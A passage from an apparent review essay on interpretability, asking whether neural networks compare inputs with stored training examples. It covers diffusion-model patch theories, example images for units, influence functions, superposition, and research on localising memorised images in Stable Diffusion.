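At the rich end, one has to explain how training changes the similarity. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that each layer learns to emphasise whatever the network's output is most sensitive to. For one training example, let g be the list of rates at which the output changes with each of the layer's inputs. (Domingos's gradients are different, because they concern changes to the weights.) The average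 gradient outer product is a table that averages gᵢgⱼ over the training examples, for every pair of inputs i and j. If W is the layer's table of weights, the proposal is that

WᵀW is proportional to the average of ggᵀ

Suppose there are two training patches, and the rates for "dark disc" and "pale surround" are (2, 0) on one and (1, 1) on the other. The average squared rate is 2.5 for the disc and 0.5 for the surround, so the layer's squared weights on the disc should add up to five times those on the surround.

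Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this for some special cases and tested it on others. Across 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. They also trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer fixed at random values and one with every layer trained. Both fitted the training pictures equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer mistakes on new ones, and its first-layer weights emphasised the pixels where glasses appear.

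The same tool showed that a network trained to detect lipstick relied mostly on the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test picture with one person's lips, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points from about 91%. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27 points, nearly to chance. A list of similar training faces would not have shown this, since those faces would presumably have resembled the test face in both the eyes and lips.

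They then added this kind of learning to ordinary kernel machines, which do keep their training examples. The machine fits the data, measures which inputs its predictions are sensitive to, scales those inputs up and the others down, and fits again. It achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks covering more than 150 datasets.

Supporters of the exemplar view can fairly count this system as evidence for it, since the system compares new inputs with stored examples and stretches its inputs much as ALCOVE does. But as the learned similarity measure improves, the stored examples explain less of the system's success. Once the measure ignores everything except the pixels around the eyes, comparing a face with 10,000 stored faces will usually give the same answer as checking those pixels against a threshold. Either way, the success is explained by which features the system learned to use,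 as it is in the circuits account. The average gradient outer product also doesn't record any particular face, because it is an average.

### Predicting a network by matching patches

The arguments for the exemplar view so far rely on formulas that require the trained network's own history. A better test would predict what a network will do from the training pictures alone. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) did this for one kind of network in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, and their result is the best evidence for the exemplar view.

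A diffusion model learns to estimate clean pictures from versions with random noise added. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a finite set of training pictures, one can write down the best possible denoiser. It compares the noisy picture with every training picture, gives each a weight that falls off exponentially with squared distance, and averages them, which is very close to Nosofsky's formula. This denoiser always ends up reproducing a training picture, because each step towards one picture increases that picture's weight at the next step, whereas real diffusion models usually produce new pictures.

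Kamb and Ganguli asked what the best denoiser would be under two restrictions that convolutional networks face. At any one step, each pixel's new value can depend only on a patch of the picture around it, and the network does the same calculation at every position. The answer is again a comparison with examples, but now of patches. For each pixel, the formula takes the noisy patch x around it and compares it with every patch p from every training picture:

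weight of p ∝ exp(−|x − a·p|² ÷ 2s²)

Here s is the current noise level and a is a scaling factor. The patch denoiser estimates the clean pixel as the weighted average of the centre pixels of the training patches. Different parts of the picture can match different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic. With one all-black and one all-white training picture, the unrestricted denoiser can produce only those two pictures, while the patch denoiser with 3 × 3 pixel patches can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

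The formula doesn't use a trained network's weights, but it does need a patch size for each step, which Kamb and Ganguli chose by comparing the formula's estimates with the network's. The best size shrinks from a large part of the picture at the start to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match, for two convolutional networks (a small ResNet and a U-Net). It includes the figures for comparison with whole training pictures.

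| Training pictures | ResNet, patches | ResNet, whole pictures | U-Net, patches | U-Net, whole pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These figures are for networks that took 150 denoising steps. With 20 steps, most were up to 0.09 lower. For the U-Net trained on faces, the best match came from comparing each patch only with patches from the same position in the training pictures, presumably because eyes and mouths always appear in about the same place.

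The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula drew them too when given the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs are already there.

This goes well beyond the algebraic claim, because it predicts individual outputs from training patches and a steep, bounded similarity like the one in psychology. It is still only evidence about behaviour, because Kamb and Ganguli derived the formula as the best solution under two restrictions, and any learner that came close to that solution would match the formula, however it worked inside. To approximate the comparison, the small ResNet must also use something more compact than the full collection of patches, since it has about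 3.5 million weights in its main layers and the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 contain about 154 million numbers. The work also examines only the network's output and not what any single unit responds to.

### How well the patch account has held up

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* independently gives a similar account and also combines patch comparisons to imitate trained networks. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion models that work with discrete symbols instead of pixel values. It also derives predictions from comparisons with training patches, where similarity depends on how many symbols differ.

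Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) question where the patches come from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, they argue that networks weight nearby pixels most heavily because those pixels are correlated in the training pictures, not because of the convolutional design. They show that the best *linear* denoiser, the Wiener filter, weights nearby pixels in much the same way. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that this pattern disappears for pictures of aligned faces, where distant pixels are correlated, and that invisibly small edits to the training pictures can change which pixels a network relies on.

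The Wiener filter is a problem for the exemplar view because it keeps no examples. It uses only the average training picture and the correlations between pixels. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compared it with several patch models by how well each predicted the pictures from NCSN++, a larger network that also has attention layers. On CIFAR-10, Kamb and Ganguli's formula had an r² of 0.66 and the Wiener filter had 0.72. The best patch model, which Niedoba and colleagues had tuned to imitate a similar network, reached 0.76. On pictures of animal faces, the Wiener filter scored 0.68 and the tuned model 0.67. The tuned model had a clearer advantage in average squared error on both datasets. But a neural network with a different design predicted NCSN++'s pictures with an r² of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so all these formulas miss much of what the networks have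 in common.

Kamb and Ganguli had found a similar limit. Their formula predicted the outputs of a U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10, with an r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for whole training pictures. The network often seemed to form a coherent object where the formula produced a mosaic.

Niedoba and colleagues also added artificial pictures to their patch model's store. These came from another diffusion model, and NCSN++ had never trained on them. Adding them raised the r² from 0.73 to 0.76 on CIFAR-10 but made no difference on human faces. If the network's output depended on comparing patches with its own training pictures, adding pictures it had never received shouldn't have helped. The improvement makes more sense if the stored patches stand in for the general statistics of photographs, which a larger sample represents better.

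Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, showed that a network's design also affects the pictures it produces. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 pictures of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, produced new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training faces, and one that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. A version with fewer features per layer produced blurred faces, even though each pixel could depend on a patch as large as in the standard version. So neither the training pictures nor the patch size is enough to predict whether a network will copy.

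Diffusion models also provide a realistic version of the toy detector's different histories. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on sets of face pictures that didn't overlap. With 100 faces or fewer in each set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000 in each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which didn't resemble the training pictures.

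Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found the same agreement with 30,000 faces in each set, even between networks of different designs. The networks' pictures were closer to each other than to the nearest training pictures. The average and the correlations of the training pixels were almost the same in both sets, and they predicted much of the result. When the researchers divided the pictures so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed much less.

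Exemplar models built from two large sets of faces could also agree with each other, because both sets contain very similar patches of eyes and a sum over either set would come out about the same. But then it hardly matters which faces the network trained on, as long as there are enough of them and they have the same statistics. The choice of faces matters a great deal when there are only 100, and the idea that a network works from particular past examples fits that case best.

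## What a unit's example images and training-data tracing can show

Researchers often present a detector as a grid of photographs, such as nine close-ups of eyes for an eye detector. They put the grid together after training, and the network never uses it, so the detector does not compare new inputs with these photographs.

### How researchers choose example images

To make a grid, a researcher runs many pictures through the trained network and records how strongly the unit responds to each one. A program then sorts the pictures by response and displays the top few. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes this search for the strongest response as one of the most common ways to study a unit.

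The four toy detectors with weights of (1, 1) got those weights in different ways. If a researcher ran the same collection through all four, their grids would be identical, even though a person set one detector's weights by hand. So a researcher can't tell from a grid which examples shaped a unit, or whether any did.

Some of the vocabulary makes this harder to see. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a program that writes a caption for a unit, such as "patches of grass near animals". It works from what the paper calls the unit's "exemplar representation":

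E = {x in X : f(x) > η}

Here f(x) is the unit's response to input x, η is a threshold, and X is the set of all possible image patches of the size the unit covers. Most of those patches have never existed as photographs. MILAN counts any patch that excites the unit enough as an exemplar, whether or not the network trained on it, which differs from how psychologists use the term. In practice MILAN uses the 15 images with the strongest responses. In one test of MILAN, the networks had trained on photographs with blurred faces, but the example images for their units showed unblurred faces.

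A grid of top images also omits weak responses. The curve detector 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, so out of a million patches it would respond to about 110,000, and a grid of nine would show fewer than one in 12,000 of those. The top images can mislead even about strong responses. One unit responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's caption for it left out the cupcakes. The MILAN paper calls such descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

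### One unit, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a worse problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. A unit's top examples from any one dataset would have looked like good evidence of what it detects, but the pattern differed between datasets. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated unit 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top ones described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

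Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined 25 randomly chosen units. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the units' top-ranked sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. The annotators also found patterns about as often (82%) in the top-ranked sentences for random directions, which there was no reason to think the model used.

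The explanation seems to be partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar patterns of activity, so each collection of text forms a cluster of points with its own position. The sentences furthest along any direction come from one edge of that cluster, so they are close to each other and tend to have something in common. Another collection has a different edge, and its top sentences have something else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found directions along which a particular word became steadily more or less common, but some of these trends held in only one collection. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

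*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that promote one particular next word. It draws its examples from a varied collection, so each set of examples comes from at least two kinds of source. This makes a consistent pattern more convincing, though the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise.

Researchers have measured how well example images predict the responses of units in image networks. In an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would also excite it strongly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with a program. The program chooses the new image most similar to any one of the nine that strongly excited the unit, so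 it is effectively a small exemplar model of the unit.

The program matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a standard image network and less well in later ones. Its accuracy fell when Klindt and colleagues made the task harder by using new images that activated the unit less strongly. Comparison with the top images is therefore useful for predicting what activates a unit most, but less so for predicting the rest of its behaviour.

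### Influence functions

Other methods start from the training data and try to identify which items shaped a unit. The direct way is to remove one picture, retrain the network and see how the unit changes, but this is too slow to repeat for a million pictures. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes it as a first-order approximation, meaning that it extrapolates from the effect of a very small change in how much one item counts in training.

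Suppose a model has one weight, the training values are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared difference between the weight and the value. Training settles on the average, 3. Without the 6, it would settle on 1.5, so removing that item lowers the weight by 1.5. The influence function estimates this change by dividing the slope of the loss on the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3, by the curvature of the total loss, which is 3 (1 from each item). The result, −1, is a third too small because the estimate ignores that removing an item also reduces the curvature. With 1,000 items, it would be only a thousandth too small.

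In a network, the slope becomes a gradient and the curvature becomes the Hessian, H, a table with an entry for every pair of weights. The influence of training item z on a quantity f is

influence of z on f = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f lists how fast f changes with each weight. The minus sign is there because the formula describes giving z slightly more weight, rather than removing it. Usually f is the loss on some test item, but it can also be a measure of what one unit does.

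Influence functions and Domingos's formula both multiply gradients together, but Domingos's formula divides up what happened in training among the examples, while influence functions estimate what would have happened with different training data. Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of an eye. Both changed the weights, so both contribute to Domingos's sum. Yet deleting one of them would hardly affect the finished detector, because it would still learn from the other.

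The Hessian is the main practical obstacle. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that the Hessians of neural networks have no inverse. Researchers therefore use approximations, which still take a lot of computation. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller tables.

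### Tracing a component to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to single components of language models and checked the results by retraining. They mostly studied induction heads, which help a transformer continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. Researchers can measure how well an induction head does this specific task, though it isn't a feature detector like the one for eyes.

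Chen and colleagues studied the period of training in which induction heads appear, using four small models of 14 to 160 million weights. They scored every training item from that period for its influence on the heads, then repeated the training without the most influential items (at most 10% of them). The heads formed later or more weakly. Removing the same number of random items made little difference, and duplicating the influential items made the heads form sooner. Many of the influential items were highly repetitive, including computer markup and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

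Identifiable training items therefore affect when a component forms. But the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had removed or duplicated the influential items. The heads kept developing even when the researchers left a random 95% of the period's items out of training. Influential items from earlier or later in training also worked as replacements.

In a further experiment, a language model wrote programs that generated new text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of the four models by about 10–16%. Text based on the smallest model's influential items raised the largest model's score more than text based on its own. These results suggest that the heads depend on a kind of pattern that many items share, and that any sufficiently repetitive text can supply it.

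The method counts an item's direct effect on the head's own weights but not effects that pass through earlier components. Chen and colleagues also tried it on sparse autoencoder features, but only as a preliminary check with selected examples. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace training data to directions of this kind more systematically. They found that a simple approximation performed about as well as standard influence functions and was more than ten times faster. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a small, readable model to a behaviour, then attributes changes in that model to individual training pairs.

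Better tracing would strengthen only the claim that past examples shaped the weights. A high influence score means that the component would have turned out differently without a given training example, not that the component refers back to that example when it runs.

### Training without the examples

A more decisive test is to remove a whole category of examples from the training data and see whether the detector still forms. If a face detector forms in a network that has never trained on a face, it can't work by comparing its input with stored faces.

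Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on pictures without faces. They used a face-detection program and two human raters to remove any picture containing a human or primate face, including cartoons and artwork, from its 1.28 million training pictures. They also dropped categories with too few pictures left, which reduced the total to about 663,000. The network still had two units in its last convolutional layer that responded significantly more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, compared with four in the ordinary AlexNet. Five more networks trained without faces each formed one or two such units.

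These units were much less selective than the ordinary ones. On average, they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next most exciting category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. They also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas the ordinary network's units preferred upright ones. Some of the difference in selectivity might come from training on about half as many pictures. The simplest reading is that features learned from other objects are enough for a rough face detector, and that training on faces makes it more selective. A ratio of 1.29 may be too low to call a unit a face detector, since the unit may be responding to something that faces share with other objects. The circuits account would also predict this for a unit built from general-purpose parts.

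The networks trained on blurred faces provide a milder version of this test, and one closer to the eye detector. MILAN captioned units in 12 of these networks and in their ordinary counterparts, and the researchers inspected every unit whose caption mentioned a face, head, nose, mouth or eyes. They counted 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142, two-thirds as many, in the blurred-face networks. Blurring leaves a face's outline, hair and position visible, so these networks still saw part of each face in training, but the 142 units responded to clear faces even though the details had been obscured.

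Some face selectivity appears before any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and found that about 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer (counting a unit separately at each position in the picture) responded more to faces than to other images. Scrambled faces didn't produce this stronger response. Training on pictures with few faces made the face units less selective, and training on a collection with extra faces made them more selective.

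Baek and colleagues also generated each untrained unit's preferred image, and these images resembled an average face more than any particular one. If the units had been trained, a researcher might well have concluded that they had learned a prototype, but this network had learned nothing and so had not averaged any faces. The resemblance is partly a result of how the researchers chose the units, because they selected those that responded to a set of 200 faces and then compared the preferred images with the same 200.

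This shows that a unit can respond to faces without having stored any faces to compare them with. It doesn't prove that ordinary face units, which are far more selective, store no faces.

Researchers can also train two networks on separate sets of examples of the same thing, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues did with diffusion models and faces. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the main result with other training methods. They also added noise to photographs of faces and compared the corrections made by two networks, each trained on a separate set of 100,000 faces. The corrections agreed closely when the noise was heavy, but their correlation was only 0.55 at the faintest noise tested. This disagreement may partly reflect the particular faces in each set, although chance differences in training could have a similar effect.

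When Pavlova and Wei slightly disturbed one of the faces in a network's training set of only ten, the network restored it, and it did so again when they disturbed the result. When they repeated this with faces it hadn't trained on, the network's first output was far from the original face, but its second was close to its first, as if the network had pulled the face towards one of the ten. A network that had memorized individual examples should behave this way. The network trained on 100,000 faces showed no such pull towards fixed pictures.

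### Similar detectors in different networks

If different networks develop the same detectors, whatever differed in their training may not matter much. Comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights can't show whether the examples mattered, because the networks all trained on the same data.

Much of the work on language models makes this kind of comparison. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) focuses on changes of random seed because they are the smallest change that could affect a unit. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the 2024 paper's method to compare five copies of a small language model over 5 million pieces of text. Late in training, only 5.7% of units had a close counterpart in another copy by their main criterion, with results ranging from 2.4% under stricter criteria to 11.3% under looser ones. Silencing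 the units with counterparts disrupted the model's predictions much more than silencing all the others, which is surprising given how few they were. The percentages need some care because each score subtracts a baseline, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that this baseline may change with the size of the model.

Single units may be the wrong things to match, because two networks can spread the same feature over their units in different ways. Sparse autoencoders might avoid that problem, but some of their features don't reappear when researchers retrain them with a new random seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features reappeared for an autoencoder with 512 features, but only 54% for one with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found 93% for an autoencoder with 15 features and cites a figure of about 30%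 for large autoencoders. A feature that appears in only one of two networks may therefore reflect a difference between the autoencoders rather than the networks.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image models that differed in design, training method and training data. For each model, they measured how similarly the last hidden layer represented 22,248 photographs of objects, and summarised those similarities with 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals and another for a certain colour. They then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with a typical 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model.

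People found the more widely shared dimensions easier to understand. Human raters found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Differences in training data, design and training method didn't explain which dimensions were shared. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so random weights may be enough to produce a weakly face-selective unit but not this common structure. However, the dimensions specific to one model accounted for as much of its similarity structure as the shared ones did. These model-specific dimensions could depend on particular examples, but they could just as well result from design or chance.

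*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites similar findings for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and Places-365, a collection of scenes. It suggests that the similarity may come from structure the datasets share. If two networks train on different photographs and both develop an eye detector, none of those photographs was necessary, since each network developed the detector without the other's photographs. Each network might still have stored eyes from its own photographs, but, as with the diffusion models' faces, which ones it stored would hardly matter.

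### Networks that cite their training examples

Some networks identify particular training examples because their designers added a mechanism for it. In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) numbered every training picture and trained a network to output each picture's number. A new picture also activates some of these outputs, and the network returns the training pictures whose outputs are highest.

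In the simplest design, the cited picture also determines the answer, so a network that cites a picture of a 7 has classified the input as a 7. It classifies by way of individual examples, and its output layer has one unit for each, much as ALCOVE had one hidden node for each. On CIFAR-10, however, a network trained purely to identify individual pictures classified only 30% of new ones correctly. When half of its training targets were other pictures from the same class, accuracy rose to 65%, but the network then identified fewer than half of its training pictures.

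A second design has two branches, one for the class and one for the picture's number. It classified more accurately, and its better version reached 83% on CIFAR-10. But the branch that chooses the class doesn't use the number, so the number doesn't show that the cited picture was the reason for the answer. The picture probably has something in common with the input as the network represents it, because the two branches share earlier layers.

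Ordinary networks have no such outputs, and Kayyam and colleagues say these networks often lose explicit references to individual training items. Adding and training a branch that produces citations would create a new ability, so the citations wouldn't show how the original network worked.

Steerling, a language model designed to be interpretable, cites training text without a special branch. A search finds the training passages whose internal representations are closest to that of the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that the similarity scores from this search don't come from the model's own computation and don't estimate the effect of removing a passage. Retraining the model without a cited passage might therefore produce the same output.

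## Whether single training examples can be found in particular units

A network can store individual examples, at least when there are few of them, as the diffusion model trained on ten faces did. It might store each example in its own unit, as ALCOVE does, or spread each example over many units that also have other functions.

### A toy network with two hidden units

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network small enough to draw. Its inputs are artificial lists of 10,000 features. Each feature is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input has about ten active features. The researchers scaled all the inputs to the same length. The network compresses each list into two hidden numbers and then tries to restore it:

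h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table applied in the opposite direction, and b is a list of biases. Two numbers can't carry 10,000 features, so the network loses most of them.

With a small training set, the network represented whole training inputs. The researchers plotted the values of its two hidden units for each training input, and the points formed a regular polygon with one corner per input. But the weights for the separate features looked disordered.

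Arranging stored inputs in a polygon lets the network pick them out one at a time. Suppose six training inputs have no active features in common and lie at the corners of a hexagon, each 1 unit from its centre. A corner's dot product with itself is 1, with each neighbour it is 0.5, and with the others it is negative. If the biases subtract the equivalent of 0.5 from each dot product, ReLU removes everything except the matching input, which the network can then restore.

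This is a clear case of the mechanistic claim, because the network keeps separable traces of its training examples and its output depends on which of them the current input matches. But neither hidden unit stores a single example, since each example is stored as a direction across both units.

With thousands of training inputs, the network represented features instead. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the two-dimensional space each training input had to itself:

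D = |h|² ÷ (sum of (ĥ · hⱼ)² over all training inputs j)

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1. For T inputs spaced evenly around a circle, this comes to 2/T. The small training sets matched that figure closely. In larger sets each input's share was tiny, while the same measure for the five main features was high.

In between, neither pattern was clear, and more training data made the network worse on new inputs before making it better. This is a form of "double descent", in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. The intermediate stage ran from about 700 to 5,000 training inputs. When the independent researcher Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment, it ran from about 100 to 20,000, and nobody could explain the difference.

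Jermyn also tested what triggers the change. Stronger weight decay didn't shift it, but the frequency of the features did. Networks learned general features once each feature had appeared in roughly ten training inputs. In another test, an input that appeared five times among 30,000 replaced one of the five features in the pentagon, so a single network can hold both general features and stored examples. When more than five inputs were repeated, five of them replaced all the features.

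If real networks behave like this, they should develop a general feature for eyes early, because eyes appear in thousands of photographs. The individual examples they store should mostly be duplicated or unusual ones. Chris Olah found a hint of this in a network with 512 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. A few training digits scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones on a version of the measure above, and they tended to look strange. Olah called this far from conclusive. The toy experiment also used inputs that hardly overlap, to make the effect as extreme as possible.

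### Mislabelled pictures

One way to find memorised examples in a more realistic network is to train it on some pictures with wrong labels. If a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", a network that classifies it as a truck must have memorised it, because nothing in the picture supports that label. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave wrong labels to 10% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained a small image classifier on the whole collection.

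They then took 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures. For each picture, they switched off units one at a time, from most to least important for the network's answer, until the answer changed. A unit here is one detector at every position in the picture. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 units for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. For more than 90% of the mislabelled pictures, it took fewer than ten.

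The search favoured units whose removal did little harm to other training pictures. The researchers added random noise to each picture and averaged the results so that the search wouldn't exploit tiny quirks of the input. They also averaged the counts over 30 training runs. The units were scattered over many layers, contrary to an earlier belief that memorisation happens in the last few.

However, a small count may reflect how fragile an answer is as well as where it is stored. Training on thousands of correctly labelled frogs pushes the network towards "frog", so slight damage could be enough to make it call a mislabelled frog a frog again. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the information is spread across layers. The researchers reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it alone, using only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network then gave nearly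 all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels again, although the retrained layer had never been trained on them. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those answers.

Maini and colleagues also showed that training can force memorisation into chosen units. They kept some units always active and assigned each training picture a few extra units that were active only when the network trained on that picture. After training, they switched off all the extra units.

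| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Extra units on | Extra units off |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training pictures (wrong label counts as correct) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Correctly labelled training pictures | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New pictures | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Ordinary dropout, which switches off units at random during training, had no such effect, and the network still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels. Most of the pictures with unchanged labels that the network stopped classifying correctly were ambiguous, unusual or, on inspection, mislabelled in the original collection. So the units that stayed on were enough to classify typical pictures. This fits the circuits account of how networks detect common things such as eyes, if exceptions are stored separately. But the training method created this separation, and nothing in ordinary training would keep the two so far apart.

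### Units that respond mainly to one picture

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, started from the units instead. They studied image encoders that learn without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. For each unit they calculated a score called UnitMem:

UnitMem = (a − r) ÷ (a + r)

Here a is the unit's average response to several altered versions of the training picture that excites it most, and r is its average response to all the other training pictures. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every picture and 1 if it responds to only one. A score of 0.5 means that a is three times r, and 0.75 means that a is seven times r.

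High-scoring units appeared in every layer. The researchers also calculated an equivalent score for whole classes of pictures. In an encoder trained without labels, most units scored higher for a single picture than for any class. In a network trained with labels, most units in the later layers scored higher for a class. This makes sense, because the encoder was trained to tell each picture apart from all the others.

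A high score could mean that a unit detects something common to many pictures, such as a wheel. To test this, Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores using only pictures of cars, nearly all of which have wheels. A wheel detector would respond to most of them and score low, but some units still scored very high. In another check, they trained a single unit further on one picture, and its score rose from 0.754 to 0.826 while the scores of untouched units stayed the same.

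The wheel test rules out only widely shared features. A detector for something rare, such as a particular kind of reflection, would also respond strongly to a few pictures and weakly to the rest. The curve detector 3b:379 rarely responds strongly, so it might well get a high UnitMem score without storing any particular curve. The score doesn't include a comparison with pictures outside the training set, which would help to distinguish detectors for rare features from units that store particular examples.

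The best evidence that the score is related to memorisation comes from a different measure, which compares encoders trained with and without a given picture. Pictures that made more difference to the encoders by this measure also tended to be the top pictures for high-scoring units. The 26 highest-scoring units in one encoder's last convolutional layer had only 15 different top pictures, and the most memorised of these was the top picture for five units. But this link may be indirect, because an unusual picture is likely both to be memorised and to contain rare features that activate a selective unit.

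Removing the highest-scoring 10% of units in each layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 53%. Removing random units lowered it to 58%, and removing the lowest-scoring ones to 63%. The high-scoring units therefore help classify new pictures, so they probably do more than recognise old ones.

### Copied pictures in image generators

Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model that generates pictures from text, has memorised some of its training pictures and reproduces them almost exactly when given their captions. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the units responsible for this memorisation in the layers through which the text influences the picture.

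The NeMo method first finds units that respond unusually strongly to a memorised caption, and switches them off until the copying stops. It then switches the units back on one at a time and discards any that don't affect the copying. For pictures that the model copied exactly, a median of four units remained, and for 28 of these pictures only one did. Switching off these units lowered the similarity between the generated pictures and the original from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random units in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80.

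Some of these units were linked to many training pictures, although they at first appear tied to single ones. One unit was involved in copying several pictures of people and another in copying podcast covers, and together the two accounted for 17% of the exactly copied pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues also cautioned that the units trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reported even more sharing, with different groups of memorised captions leading to largely the same small set of neurons.

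Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on NeMo, later challenged both findings in *Finding DoRI*. They removed the weights that each method had identified, then looked for another way to produce the supposedly deleted pictures. A caption reaches the model as a list of numbers, so they used 50 steps of gradient descent to adjust those numbers to reproduce each picture. The table shows the share of pictures that the model could copy.

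| Pictures and treatment | With the original caption | With adjusted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, after removing NeMo's weights | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, after removing the other method's weights | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, nothing removed | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because a long enough search could in principle add a picture that the model didn't already contain. Adding one took more than 500 steps, ten times as many as the test allowed.

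Kowalczuk and colleagues also found 100 widely scattered lists of numbers that all produced the same memorised picture. Patterns of activity inside the model varied about as much across these lists as across 100 captions for different pictures. The weights each method picked out also varied from list to list. Adjusting all the model's weights, rather than removing some, cut the copying rate to 2% without lowering picture quality.

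So NeMo had found part of the mechanism that produces a picture from a caption, and the model could still produce the picture in other ways. These models store particular training pictures, but the storage seems to be spread over much of the network.

### Keys and values in language models

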